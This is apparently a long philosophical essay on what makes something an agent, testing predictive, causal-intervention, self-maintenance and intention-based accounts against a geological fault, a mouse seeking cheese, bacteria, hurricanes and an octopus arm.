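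The result is a bigger problem for identifying somebody's real goals than for telling agents from devices. The hopeless chess player and the brilliant loser are both agents, so an observer needn't choose between them to decide whether a player is an agent. But the person who wants nothing and follows *π* anyway is just a device described as an agent, and the person who wants exactly what *π* prescribes has the same kind of desire as the one attributed to the fault in the last row of the table. If such descriptions count as agent descriptions, then every system has one about as simple as its best device description, and comparing the two can't show whether the system is an agent.

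The observer therefore has to limit the possible goals and mistakes beforehand, as Orseau and colleagues do in the grid by allowing only four goals and one kind of mistake. Dennett limits the goals by attributing the desires that a system ought to have, and for people he starts with survival, comfort, food and the absence of pain. There is no such list for a geological fault. That is a good reason not to call a fault an agent, but it comes from what the observer already knows about faults, not from the record of inputs and outputs.

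### Changing what follows from an action

A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for stopping the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example to argue that a method such as *Agents and Devices* may mistake such an object for an agent because it considers only what a system actually does. The rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose that a system is an agent if it would have followed a different policy had its actions affected the world differently.

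The rock isn't a very strong counterexample, since "stays where it is" predicts its behaviour perfectly and is simpler than any desire about water. The better objection to Orseau and colleagues is that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a rule for them is already so short that a goal can't give a shorter description.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their own method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. A mouse that wants cheese should go right, which succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. Changing the ice or the usual place of the cheese changes what it should do:

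| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | Right |

A wind-up mouse that always turns right behaves just like the real mouse while the ice and the cheese stay as they were at first, however long the observer watches. If somebody moves the cheese to the left for a long series of trials, the real mouse will start turning left, but the wind-up mouse will keep turning right.

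Kenton and colleagues describe such experiments with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second when everything else stays fixed. In the mouse's graph, an arrow runs from its choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. For each of these three variables, they add a mechanism variable, which represents the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. Most causal models have no arrows between mechanisms. For example, the law that makes air colder at higher altitudes doesn't change when someone moves a mountain. But the mouse's policy depends on how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to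 be, so arrows run from both of those mechanisms to the policy.

An observer can discover the graph by experiment. For each pair of variables, she changes the first, holds all the others fixed and checks whether the second changes. She does the same for the mechanisms, then runs two more checks on every arrow between mechanisms. In the first, she stops the variable at the start of the arrow from affecting anything else, to find out whether it matters in itself or only as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops caring about the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. In the second check, she stops the mouse's choice from having any effects. If its policy then no longer responds to where the cheese is, it had been responding because of what the choice could achieve. If an arrow passes both checks, the variable whose mechanism it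 points to is a decision, and the variable whose mechanism it starts from is something the agent values.

The mouse must be able to find out about the changes. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, tests nothing, so the observer has to move it for many trials and wait until the mouse's behaviour settles. If the subject is a person, she can say what has changed.

Kenton and colleagues prove that under five assumptions the procedure finds exactly the right decisions and goals. Two of these assumptions limit what the proof can show. The first is that agents always choose what serves their goals best. Armstrong and Mindermann say that observation can't supply this sort of assumption about rationality. Without it, the procedure would mistake a mouse that hated cheese and always made the worst choice for a mouse that loved cheese, though it would still identify the mouse as an agent.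 The second is that only the mechanisms of decisions respond in the way the checks detect. Because the theorem assumes this, it doesn't show that only an agent could pass the checks. The support for that claim has to come from examples and from how well it fits what people mean by acting for a reason.

The disagreement with the predictive approach is narrower than it may seem. After the observer moves the cheese, her evidence is still a record of inputs and outputs. If the cheese had moved by chance, a record of the same events would have served her equally well, and the method of Orseau and colleagues could have used it. Intervening lets her make the informative change instead of waiting for it to happen. If she only watches, and the right change never happens, she can't tell the two mice apart.

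### Stronger buildings and stiffer rock

For a fault that runs under a town, the simplest graph has an arrow from stress to slip and another from slip to damaged buildings. Suppose engineers rebuild the town so that no earthquake can damage it. The fault would slip as before, and it would also do so if they made the buildings so fragile that every tremor flattened them. If the fault had been slipping in order to destroy the town, it would have no reason to slip once the town was safe. No arrow runs from the mechanism for damage to the mechanism for slip, so slipping isn't a decision about the town.

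No one has tested whether rebuilding a town changes how the fault beneath it slips, which would take several centuries. The evidence comes instead from the friction law, which seismologists have tested on rock in laboratories. It gives the speed of slip from the stress and the age of the contacts, and has no term for anything on the ground above. This is stronger evidence than a record from one fault could provide, but it depends on knowing how faults work.

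The fault's own stress is a harder test than buildings, because nothing that happens to buildings can affect the fault. The model fault loses 1 megapascal of stress for every metre it slips. If the surrounding rock were twice as stiff, the fault would lose 2 megapascals per metre and regain stress twice as fast between earthquakes. It would slip 1.5 metres every 50 years instead of 3 metres every 100. Above 15 megapascals per metre, it would creep instead of having earthquakes. A small change in how much stress each metre of slip relieves thus changes the fault's behaviour a good deal, which looks like adaptation.

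A fault's policy is the rule that links its stress and the age of its contacts to how fast it slips. The stiffness of the surrounding rock isn't part of this rule. Stiffer rock changes the fault's behaviour by changing the course of its stress, just as a steeper floor would change where the wind-up mouse ends up. An observer who recorded only the dates of earthquakes could easily mistake the shorter intervals for a new policy. Kenton and colleagues admit that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the observer includes. The second check would help the observer here. If slipping no longer relieved stress, the next slip would still come sooner in stiffer rock, because the plates would load the fault faster. A firm, by contrast, would have no reason to take notice of its customers if its prices no longer affected its sales.

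### A score for pursuing a goal

Kenton and colleagues give a yes-or-no answer, but goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure it by combining causal graphs with Dennett's idea that attributing goals is justified when it helps prediction. Their mouse can see which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To score the mouse, they consider imaginary mice that want cheese with every degree of competence, and that behave as randomly as that degree of competence allows. They find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one, and then ask how much better it does than a coin toss. For a single choice among *n* options, the score is

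score = average of ln *q*(choice) − ln(1/*n*),

where *q*(choice) is the probability that the best imaginary mouse gives to what the real mouse does. Here the best imaginary mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so the first term is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. The second is ln ½, or −0.69. The score is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as unlikely to be doing so by accident. If nothing the mouse does can affect the cheese, its score is 0.

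MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated walker that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made the walker's choices more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when they allowed other possible goals, because the walker headed for the nearest part of the target and so appeared to be aiming at that part alone.

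They avoid trivial utility functions by requiring that the goal concern something other than the system's own actions, for example the cheese. Otherwise, any system with a fixed rule would get the maximum score, because its goal could be to do whatever it does. For the same reason, they say, measuring how far a language model aims at producing its own text would be uninformative.

This precaution isn't enough to exclude the fault. We can treat each year as a choice between holding and slipping, and assume that every slip damages the town. The model fault holds in 99 years out of 100. The best imaginary fault with a preference about damage also holds with probability 0.99, which gives a first term of −0.06 and a score of 0.64 out of a possible 0.69. On this measure, the fault pursues a goal concerning the town more than three times as strongly as the mouse pursues cheese. If the observer also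 considers whether the fault does better or worse than chance, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest one could, the measure assigns it the goal of sparing the town when she counts by the year, but of wrecking the town when she counts by the century, because the fault slips in every century.

The fault scores high because the measure compares it with a coin toss, and almost any real fault is easier to predict than one that slips at random in about half of all years. Dennett and Orseau et al. both use much stronger baselines. Dennett excludes the lectern by comparing predictions made from the intentional stance with those the observer could make without it, and Orseau et al. compare agents with devices.

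Changing the consequences of slipping exposes the mistake. Once the engineers have made the town safe, slipping can't affect the damage, so the fault's score drops from 0.64 to 0, although the fault behaves exactly as it did before. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the general problem and say that looking at how behaviour changes under intervention, as Kenton and colleagues do, may separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to later work. Their measure already requires some intervention, because the observer has to be able to try out other policies in the same environment and see what follows.

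### Rules that evolution or training has fixed

Systems that behave purposefully but can no longer adapt are a hard case for the test of changed consequences. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat therefore isn't an agent by the definition of Kenton and colleagues. The same is generally true of a program that has learnt by trial and error and then stopped learning. After training, AlphaGo's network would play the same moves even if the rules changed so that the loser won. The approach of Orseau and colleagues, however, strongly favours taking the intentional stance towards the same network, so the two approaches disagree about it.

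Living things raise the same problem. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is normally over the sea. On a beach lined with hotels, they crawl inland towards the lights and keep going. If a hatchling can't change this rule, its crawl is no more a decision than the thermostat's switching. Yet most people would say that a hatchling on a dark beach is trying to reach the water.

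Kenton and colleagues reply that whether a system is an agent depends on whether it includes the process that created it. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. So is a program together with its training. By this reasoning, a species of turtle together with natural selection is also an agent, provided that lights on the beach would eventually cause the species to evolve a different rule. They consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

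Widening the boundary to include whatever produced the system explains why the thermostat and the hatchling seem purposeful, but it puts agency in an odd place. It may be fair to say that an engineer, not the thermostat, wanted the room warm. But natural selection doesn't want anything, and it is the hatchling that crawls. The wider boundary also lets more things count as agents. The lectern and its carpenter together are an agent, since the carpenter would have built it lower for shorter speakers. This is harmless as long as nobody concludes that the lectern alone is an agent.

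The fault still fails the test, however, if the system includes the process that created it. That process consists of moving plates, cooling rock and earlier earthquakes, all of which would have been the same if slips had been harmless to buildings or had made them stronger. The fault could pass only if the system also included people. Engineers at a geothermal plant, for example, may pump water into a fault and stop when the shaking starts to crack walls. If the walls were stronger, they would pump for longer and the fault would slip more. The fault and the engineers together adapt to what slipping does to buildings, but only because the engineers do.

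## The answer from self-maintenance

A thermostat passes the test of changed consequences only if its designers count as part of the system, and a fault passes only if the engineers who pump water into it do. The result depends on where the system ends, and so far an observer has always decided that. Some biologists and philosophers think an agent instead sets its own boundary by making and repairing its own parts. They think its goals also come from this activity, because it will cease to exist if it stops.

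### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), a paper with the same title as the blog post on hurricanes, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They consider this description uncontroversial and derive three conditions from it.

The first requirement is individuality, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A pen, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every system needed an observer to mark it off, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another, and so on without end. So some individuals must exist without anyone marking them off, but it doesn't follow that every agent must be one of them.

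The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the active source of its dealings with the environment. Supplying the energy can't be what matters, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can it be a matter of which side has more influence on the movement. Except for a split second at the start, a woman diving off a cliff moves much like one who has fallen off it, and gravity dominates both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask only that an agent sometimes change the terms on which it and its environment affect each other. In slightly simplified notation:

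d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

*S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *p* is a background condition on which *F* and *G* depend, such as whether there is ground under the agent's feet. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third breaks the symmetry because the agent's state changes *p* for a limited time. The diver's leg muscles take her from standing to falling, and she then falls by the same law as anyone else.

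Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a background condition or as part of a state. For much the same reason, Menace's beads could count as part of a rule or as part of a state. So whether a system shows asymmetry, like whether it shows adaptability, can depend on which description the modeller finds convenient.

Their third condition is normativity: the system must regulate its interactions by a norm that comes from itself. Planets follow the laws of nature but can't fail to follow them, whereas an agent can fail by its own norm. The paper includes verdicts on five cases:

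| Example | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent in the interaction listed. The person with the tremor is an agent in other ways, but the shaking is not one of her actions. A film of her hand might not show this, since she could also shake it on purpose. Barandiaran and colleagues consider such judgements much weaker when they rest on behaviour alone than on a study of the mechanisms behind it.

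### A bacterium that swims towards sugar

The full definition begins with a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. In a bacterium, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. The network also needs things from outside, such as sugar. The norm comes from the fact that some concentrations of sugar allow the network to continue and others don't, whatever any observer thinks. The system is an agent if it also changes its interaction with the environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going.

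The bacterium *E. coli* does this by swimming. When its flagella turn one way, it runs in a fairly straight line, and when they turn the other way, it tumbles and ends up facing a random direction. It senses only whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling over time, not where it is or in which direction the sugar lies. It tumbles less often while the concentration is rising.

Suppose the bacterium swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and that a run lasts two seconds if the sugar is increasing and one second if it is decreasing. After each tumble it is equally likely to go either way. On average, two runs take it 40 micrometres towards the sugar and 20 away, a gain of 20 micrometres in three seconds, ignoring the time spent tumbling. It reaches the sugar even though its direction after each tumble is random. The sugar then supplies the reactions that rebuild the membrane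 and power the flagella.

The example in the table is more specific because the swimming there depends on metabolism. How the bacterium metabolizes the sugar affects when it tumbles, so it responds to whether the sugar benefits it. But *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, because its receptors respond to the molecule regardless of what the metabolism is doing. Barandiaran and colleagues write that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts on the system like an external constraint. They leave the status of reflexes open. On a strict reading, the bacterium is an agent only when its metabolism helps regulate its swimming.

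A turtle hatchling that crawls inland towards hotel lights is a similarly doubtful case, if its crawl is a fixed reflex. But this approach at least correctly attributes the failure to the hatchling, which will die if it doesn't reach the sea. Kenton and colleagues had to include natural selection in the system to explain why the crawl seemed purposeful.

### Earthquakes that keep a fault weak

A fault seems to fail the first condition. If the plates stop moving, the fracture can stay in the ground for hundreds of millions of years, whereas a bacterium decays once its reactions have stopped for good. The contacts would also keep ageing without slip.

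The case for the fault is better if we treat it as a zone of weakness and not as a body of rock. Slip damages the rock, and later slip concentrates where the rock is damaged. Some of the damage heals between earthquakes, so a fault that stopped slipping might gradually lose its weakness. Slip and weakness then depend on each other, as the reactions and the membrane do. The damage also changes the stiffness of the rock through which the plates pull on the fault, which looks like a change in *p*. Because this damage helps keep later slip in the same place, it helps maintain one of the processes in the network. If we take the formal definition literally, the fault may well be an agent.

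However, Barandiaran and colleagues add in their discussion that an agent must compensate for deviations from its norm. When sugar becomes scarcer, the bacterium tumbles sooner and often ends up somewhere better. When a fault heals, nothing in it acts to stop the healing. It will break again if the plates keep pulling, and it would slip just as readily if slipping sealed the fracture for good. The definition itself should include this requirement, because it is what excludes the fault.

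The fault keeps its stress within a range, at least in the model. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby explained adaptive behaviour in terms of this kind of stability, but Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that theorists of self-producing systems mean something different by self-maintenance. These theorists require a system to produce itself and to be intrinsically unstable, so that it would fall apart if it stopped doing so. A variable that stays within limits meets neither requirement.

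### Hurricanes and candle flames

Hurricanes and flames are harder to exclude than faults because they fall apart when their activity stops. Warm seawater evaporates into a hurricane, and the vapour rises and condenses, releasing heat that makes the air rise faster. Surface pressure drops, more air rushes in, and the stronger wind evaporates more water. Each process enables the next, and the storm soon weakens over land. In a candle, the flame melts the wax, the wick draws it up, heat turns it into vapour, and the burning vapour supplies more heat.

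Under the 2009 definition, a system is an individual if its processes depend on one another, even if it has no skin or membrane. A hurricane's processes do depend on one another, so the lack of a clear boundary does not rule hurricanes out, although the blog post on them suggests it could.

A hurricane and a bacterium are also powered in the same way. Virgo (2023), in *Thermodynamics and the structure of living systems*, explains that physical systems away from equilibrium, living or not, are powered by differences, for example in temperature, that drive matter and energy through them. De Castro and McShea (2022), in *Applying the Prigogine view of dissipative systems to the major transitions*, report that some physicists have begun to apply words such as "adaptation" and "learning" to such systems. A grass fire even moves towards its food, since it can only spread to unburnt grass. If lifeless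 systems can behave like organisms in so many ways, there may be no sharp line between the two on which to base a definition of agency.

The usual reply is that hurricanes and flames don't make their own constraints, the things that channel their energy. The cylinder of a steam engine is a constraint because without it the steam would spread out in all directions instead of pushing the piston. Barandiaran and colleagues cite Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, who define minimal autonomous agents as chemical systems that actively constrain their own boundary conditions to maintain themselves. A cell makes its own membrane and the pumps that move ions through it against their natural flow. Poledna (2025), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Vienna, likewise argues that life begins when systems go from merely using up energy differences to actively maintaining themselves.

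This reply works well for the candle, because the flame didn't make the wick and is slowly destroying it. It works less well for the hurricane, which produces and maintains a constraint of its own, the ring of thunderstorms around the eye that channels the rising air. A defender could say that a cell has thousands of such constraints, each of which depends on others, while a hurricane has very few. That difference is large, but it is one of degree, and nobody has said how many constraints an agent needs.

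Compensation separates the cases more clearly. A hurricane weakens over cooling water, and nothing in it responds by seeking warmer water. The grass fire burns whatever it can reach, whether that leads to a dead end or a meadow. A bacterium in a poor spot, by contrast, changes what it does because the spot is poor. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes the difference as one where actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria.

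It is debatable whether any of this amounts to a norm. Warm water keeps a hurricane going just as sugar keeps a bacterium going. If "good for" only means "keeps going", then warm water is good for the hurricane, and if it means more, the extra part needs an explanation. *Living systems* compares the enactive approach, to which Barandiaran and colleagues broadly belong, with the autopoietic approach. The two share most of this theory but disagree about whether the language of purpose belongs in descriptions of living things at all.

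Human beings raise a different difficulty because many of their actions don't help them survive. A hunger striker acts as deliberately as anyone, though pursuing her aim may kill her. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that metabolism is only the simplest source of norms. Habits, social roles and patterns of brain activity can also sustain themselves, and a person can act to preserve them. Each cigarette, for example, strengthens the habit of smoking while damaging the smoker's lungs. This reply lets the account include Alice but makes it less distinctive, because as more kinds of self-sustaining pattern can supply norms, the account relies more on the requirement of compensation and less on the system being alive.

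### Living things without inputs

Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, called systems that produce themselves autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-making". Their theory conflicts with telling agents apart by inputs and outputs, because autopoietic machines have neither, according to *Notes on Autopoiesis*, a set of reading notes on their work. Outside events can disturb such a machine, which then changes internally in ways that compensate.

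Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, call a network operationally closed when its processes enable one another, as a cell's reactions and membrane do. "Closed" describes how the processes are organised, so a closed system can still exchange matter and energy with its surroundings, as bacteria do when they take in sugar and give off waste. Sugar that enters the cell sets off changes, but the cell's structure determines what those changes are, so the same dose might speed up one cell's growth and have no effect on another's.

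Put like that, the point is compatible with Floridi's method, which allows a system's response to depend on its state as well as its input. Menace's response to an X depends on its beads, but the X is still an input. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves include the state of the environment in their equation for how the agent changes, which is hard to distinguish from giving the agent an input.

A more serious version of the complaint is that a record of inputs and outputs depends on a boundary somebody has already drawn. It shows what crosses the boundary but not what maintains it. If a tiny steel machine took in sugar, gave off the same waste as a bacterium and tumbled at the same moments, the two records could be identical for an hour, even though only the bacterium had been rebuilding itself.

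An observer could still tell the bacterium from the machine without opening either of them. If she withheld sugar for long enough, the bacterium would fall apart, while the machine would only stop and would start again when she restored the sugar. She could also block one process at a time, for example with a drug that stops the cell building its membrane, and see whether the others failed. Many records of inputs and outputs therefore don't show self-maintenance, but interventions can reveal it if the observer is willing to test whether the system can be destroyed, rather than assume it will last.

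### The boundary as a statistical screen

A Markov blanket is meant to let us find a system's boundary in the data, without anyone drawing it first. It is a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside, so that once we know the values of those variables, knowing the outside gives us no more information about the inside.

Suppose a cat can learn about the weather only by looking at a window. The window is wet on 90 per cent of rainy mornings and 10 per cent of dry ones. The cat stays in bed on 80 per cent of mornings when the window is wet and 20 per cent when it isn't. It therefore stays in bed on 74 per cent of rainy mornings (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) but only 26 per cent of dry ones, so its behaviour is a good guide to the weather. But the window screens the cat off from the weather, because once we know that the window is wet, the chance that the cat is in bed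 is 80 per cent whether or not it is raining.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) defines a thing, or "particle", as a set of internal states and the blanket around them. The blanket has sensory states and active states, and the internal states can influence the active ones. Each possible history of the blanket has a most likely internal history and a set of probabilities for what happened outside. The internal history therefore carries information about the outside, and we can read it as a belief, just as we could read the cat's staying in bed as a belief that it is raining. This is part of the free energy principle, which its supporters apply to any distinct thing.

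That generality is a problem for anyone who hopes to use blankets to identify agents. Kiverstein and colleagues defend the principle but accept that it applies to swinging pendulums and Watt governors. When two pendulums synchronize because they hang from the same beam, the movement of each carries information about the other, so we can describe each as inferring what the other is doing.

A fault has a blanket too, at least roughly. The plates and other earthquakes affect its interior through the rock at its edge, so anyone who knew exactly how the edge had moved would learn almost nothing more about the interior by studying the plates. (The Moon's gravity pulls on the interior directly, but it pulls on Alice's interior too.)

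Friston and colleagues do not treat all particles alike. They make three distinctions:

| Kind of particle | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Inert: has no active states | Active: has them |
| Dissipative: random fluctuations affect its path | Conservative: they don't, typically because it is large |
| Ordinary: its active states influence its internal states directly | Strange: they do so only by way of its sensory states |

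A strange particle has to infer what it is doing, much as it infers what is happening around it. Alice is a good candidate. Her brain finds out where her foot is through nerves in her muscles and joints, and if the foot goes numb she has to look. Friston and colleagues write that strange particles have "apparent autonomy or agency" and suggest they may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour, but don't claim that every strange particle is an agent.

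Whether the fault is ordinary depends on which variables we record. If its active states are the movements of rock at its edge, it is ordinary, because when the interior pushes on that rock, the rock pushes directly back. But if its active states are the seismic waves that have left the fault, and its sensory states are the waves that arrive, an outgoing wave can affect the interior only by bouncing off something and coming back as an incoming wave. The fault then has the same connections as a strange particle, and at many kilometres long, it is presumably large enough to be conservative.

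Kiverstein and colleagues make a more useful distinction. In what they call mere active inference, a system such as a pendulum only mirrors its surroundings and can't change its relation to them. In adaptive active inference, a system selects actions according to their expected results. A simulated bacterium did this in work by Tschantz and colleagues when it learnt to swim towards food. The fault would fall into the first group. But this distinction brings back the idea that an agent regulates its own interactions, and that idea, rather than the blanket, excludes the fault.

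Critics doubt that the mathematics can express that idea. Kiverstein and colleagues report an argument by Aguilera and colleagues that the assumptions behind the free energy principle hold only where a system and its environment influence each other symmetrically. If so, the principle can't represent the second of the three conditions for agency. Other critics argue that it can't represent history either, because a system that returns to a steady state retains no trace of how it got there, whereas organisms learn and develop. Friston and colleagues avoid part of this objection by working with whole paths and not assuming a steady state. But they assume that the rule governing the system stays the same over the period they study, and they leave slower changes such as learning to be treated separately. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too early to give up on combining the two approaches,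 but say much of the formal work remains to be done.

### The arm and the octopus

About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When an octopus fetches food, the arm has to bend at the right points to bring the food to the mouth, and the arm's own nerves determine where it bends. A severed arm can keep its reflexes for up to three hours. This is the evidence behind the claim by Figà-Talamanca that an arm meets Floridi's criteria. It senses and handles objects, moves without instructions from the brain, and stores patterns of movement that the animal has probably acquired through experience. (The last of these is the least certain, since the octopus stores what it learns about particular objects in its central brain.)

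Yet Figà-Talamanca denies that the arm is an agent. If a severed arm picked up food and bent exactly as it would in fetching, there would be no mouth for the food to go to, so nothing would make the movement fetching rather than inspecting the food or just twitching. The movement has a purpose only as part of what the whole octopus does. He says that the arm lacks functional unity, meaning that it can pursue goals but can't generate its own. He thinks that the octopus's brain lacks it too, because the brain can perhaps generate goals but can't pursue them without the body.

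One objection is that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship. He replies that we can still describe what each sailor does as intentional when we look at that sailor alone, which isn't true of a compass. This seems right, but it shows that the argument combines an idea about whether an observer can interpret a movement without seeing the rest of the system with an idea about where the system's goals come from. A spy is still an agent even though her behaviour may make no sense to anyone who doesn't know about her network, so the argument has to rest mostly on where the goals come from.

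Barandiaran and colleagues' definition gives a reason to count the whole octopus as the individual, and this reason doesn't depend on interpretation. The arm needs blood from the rest of the octopus, and the octopus needs its arms to bring food, so they belong to one network. A worker honeybee and her hive depend on each other in much the same way, but the bee seems to be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues allow self-maintaining systems to exist inside larger ones, so the bee and the hive could both qualify. The arm has a weaker claim than the bee because it can't feed itself when it is alone. A bee away from the hive will drink nectar when she runs low on energy, which keeps her alive for a while, but a severed arm that grasped a crab would get no nourishment from it.

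## The answer from intentions, and what it decides about moral agency

On the oldest view of agency, an agent acts for reasons, and whether a movement has a reason behind it depends on what the mover believes and wants. So a severed octopus arm that grasps a crab isn't fetching food, because nothing in the arm wants food. Feedback, successful prediction and self-repair may be evidence that something is an agent, but they don't make it one. This view excludes earthquakes, since nobody thinks rock has beliefs. Floridi leaves minds out of his account, so he has to exclude earthquakes in some other way.

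### Reasons and causes

A woman on a station platform raises her arm. She may be waving to a friend or stretching, and a film of the arm could look the same in both cases. We could find out by asking her why she did it. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces the modern debate to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued that an action is intentional if a special sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, in which the answer gives the agent's reasons. The question "Why did the fault slip?" can be answered only with a cause, which is that the stress overcame the friction.

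Donald Davidson built on this. As Fourie summarises him, a person's main reason for acting is a favourable attitude, such as a desire, paired with a belief. The woman wants her friend to see her and believes that waving will achieve this. The pair makes sense of the wave and also causes it. The cause matters because people can have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. A man who visits his rich aunt may both love her and hope to inherit her house, and his reason is whichever of these made him go.

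In his essay "Agency", Davidson held that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. In Greek legend, Oedipus kills an old man on the road without knowing that the man is his father. "Striking the old man" and "killing his father" describe the same event, and Oedipus intended it only under the first. That is enough to make killing his father something he did. An earthquake also has many descriptions, such as "the slipping of the fault" and "the ruin of the town", but it isn't intentional under any of them. Under Davidson's criterion, then, an agent can do something without meaning to, but not every harmful event is an action.

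In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) lists five conditions that theorists of action typically set. The table applies them to Alice pulling a child back from the road, to a computer and to a geological fault. The verdicts on the computer are Johnson's.

| Condition | Alice | Computer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has an internal mental state that includes beliefs, desires and an "intending to act" | Yes | No | No |
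| An outward, physical event occurs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internal state causes the event, which is rationally directed at some state of the world | Yes | Yes | Causes it, but without direction |
| The event has an effect on the world outside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The effect falls on something that it can harm or help | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fault meets almost as many of the listed conditions as the computer does, because most of them concern outward events and their effects. The distinction between the two therefore depends almost entirely on the mental state in the first row.

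A belief and a desire can cause the right movement without making it intentional. Suppose a waiter wants to go home early and believes that his manager would send him home if he dropped a tray. The thought makes him so nervous that his hands shake, and he drops it. His belief and desire gave him a reason to drop the tray and caused him to drop it, yet he didn't do it on purpose. Requiring an intention as well doesn't completely solve the problem, since he might have intended to drop the tray a minute later, and that intention might have made his hands shake.

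Harry Frankfurt's solution in "The Problem of Action" was to look at what happens during a movement instead of what came before it. Someone who acts guides the movement and is ready to correct it if it goes wrong. The nervous waiter wasn't guiding the tray. Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings. The legs may follow the same pattern, but only the first spider is moving its own legs. It has nothing like a plan that it could think over or give up, so guidance seems to require less than full intention.

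Guidance brings this view closer to the view that agents pursue goals, because an observer can look for guidance by putting a pebble in the spider's way. But the observer also has to decide who or what is doing the guiding. A woman's pupils widen as the light fades and narrow when it returns, but some mechanism in her adjusts them, rather than the woman herself. There is no generally accepted account of when guidance belongs to the whole creature and when only to a part.

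### Dogs, trees and companies

Philosophers disagree about how much of a mind an agent needs. In Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), dogs are agents because they perform acts, but only people are *rational* agents, because only people can deliberate on reasons. A tree is not an agent, because its leaves don't grow as the result of any act. Coeckelbergh (2009) similarly draws the line between cats and plants. On the standard account he describes, a mental state such as a desire or a decision has to produce the action, but it needn't be free or rational. Johnson requires more, because she thinks that an intending to act arises from the agent's freedom. A cat may not meet her requirement, and a geological fault meets neither hers nor the standard account's.

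Companies are a harder case than cats, and Fourie sets out a long argument about them. Peter French held that a company has intentions of its own because its organisational chart and decision-making rules turn what many people want into one corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that intentions literally exist only in conscious minds, so a company has them only in an "as if" sense. Christian List counts a company as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The disagreement is about whether an intention is a kind of experience or a function that something inside a system performs. If it is a function, some machines may have intentions as well. Nothing in a fault performs this function, since its stress doesn't represent how the fault would like things to be.

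The view that agents act for reasons allows that we can recognise an agent from outside, though it is sometimes taken to rule this out. People recognise each other's intentions all day from what they see and hear. The view implies only that a record of inputs and outputs is evidence of agency, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Anyone who agrees with Dennett that successful prediction is all there is to having beliefs and desires doesn't need a separate answer from intentions.

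In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), Van Lier tries to keep the idea of control without saying much about minds. She objects that if Alice and an earthquake are both agents, the word "agent" means no more than "cause" or "force". This is a good objection to LoA1, but she treats LoA1 as Floridi and Sanders's full definition of an agent and leaves out the properties they add to exclude earthquakes. In her own account, an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, for example, but it settles when to eat, and how fast and by which route to get to the food. Van Lier takes this idea from the philosopher Helen Steward, who thinks it is incompatible with a wholly deterministic world, but Van Lier requires only that things *appear* to be up to the agent.

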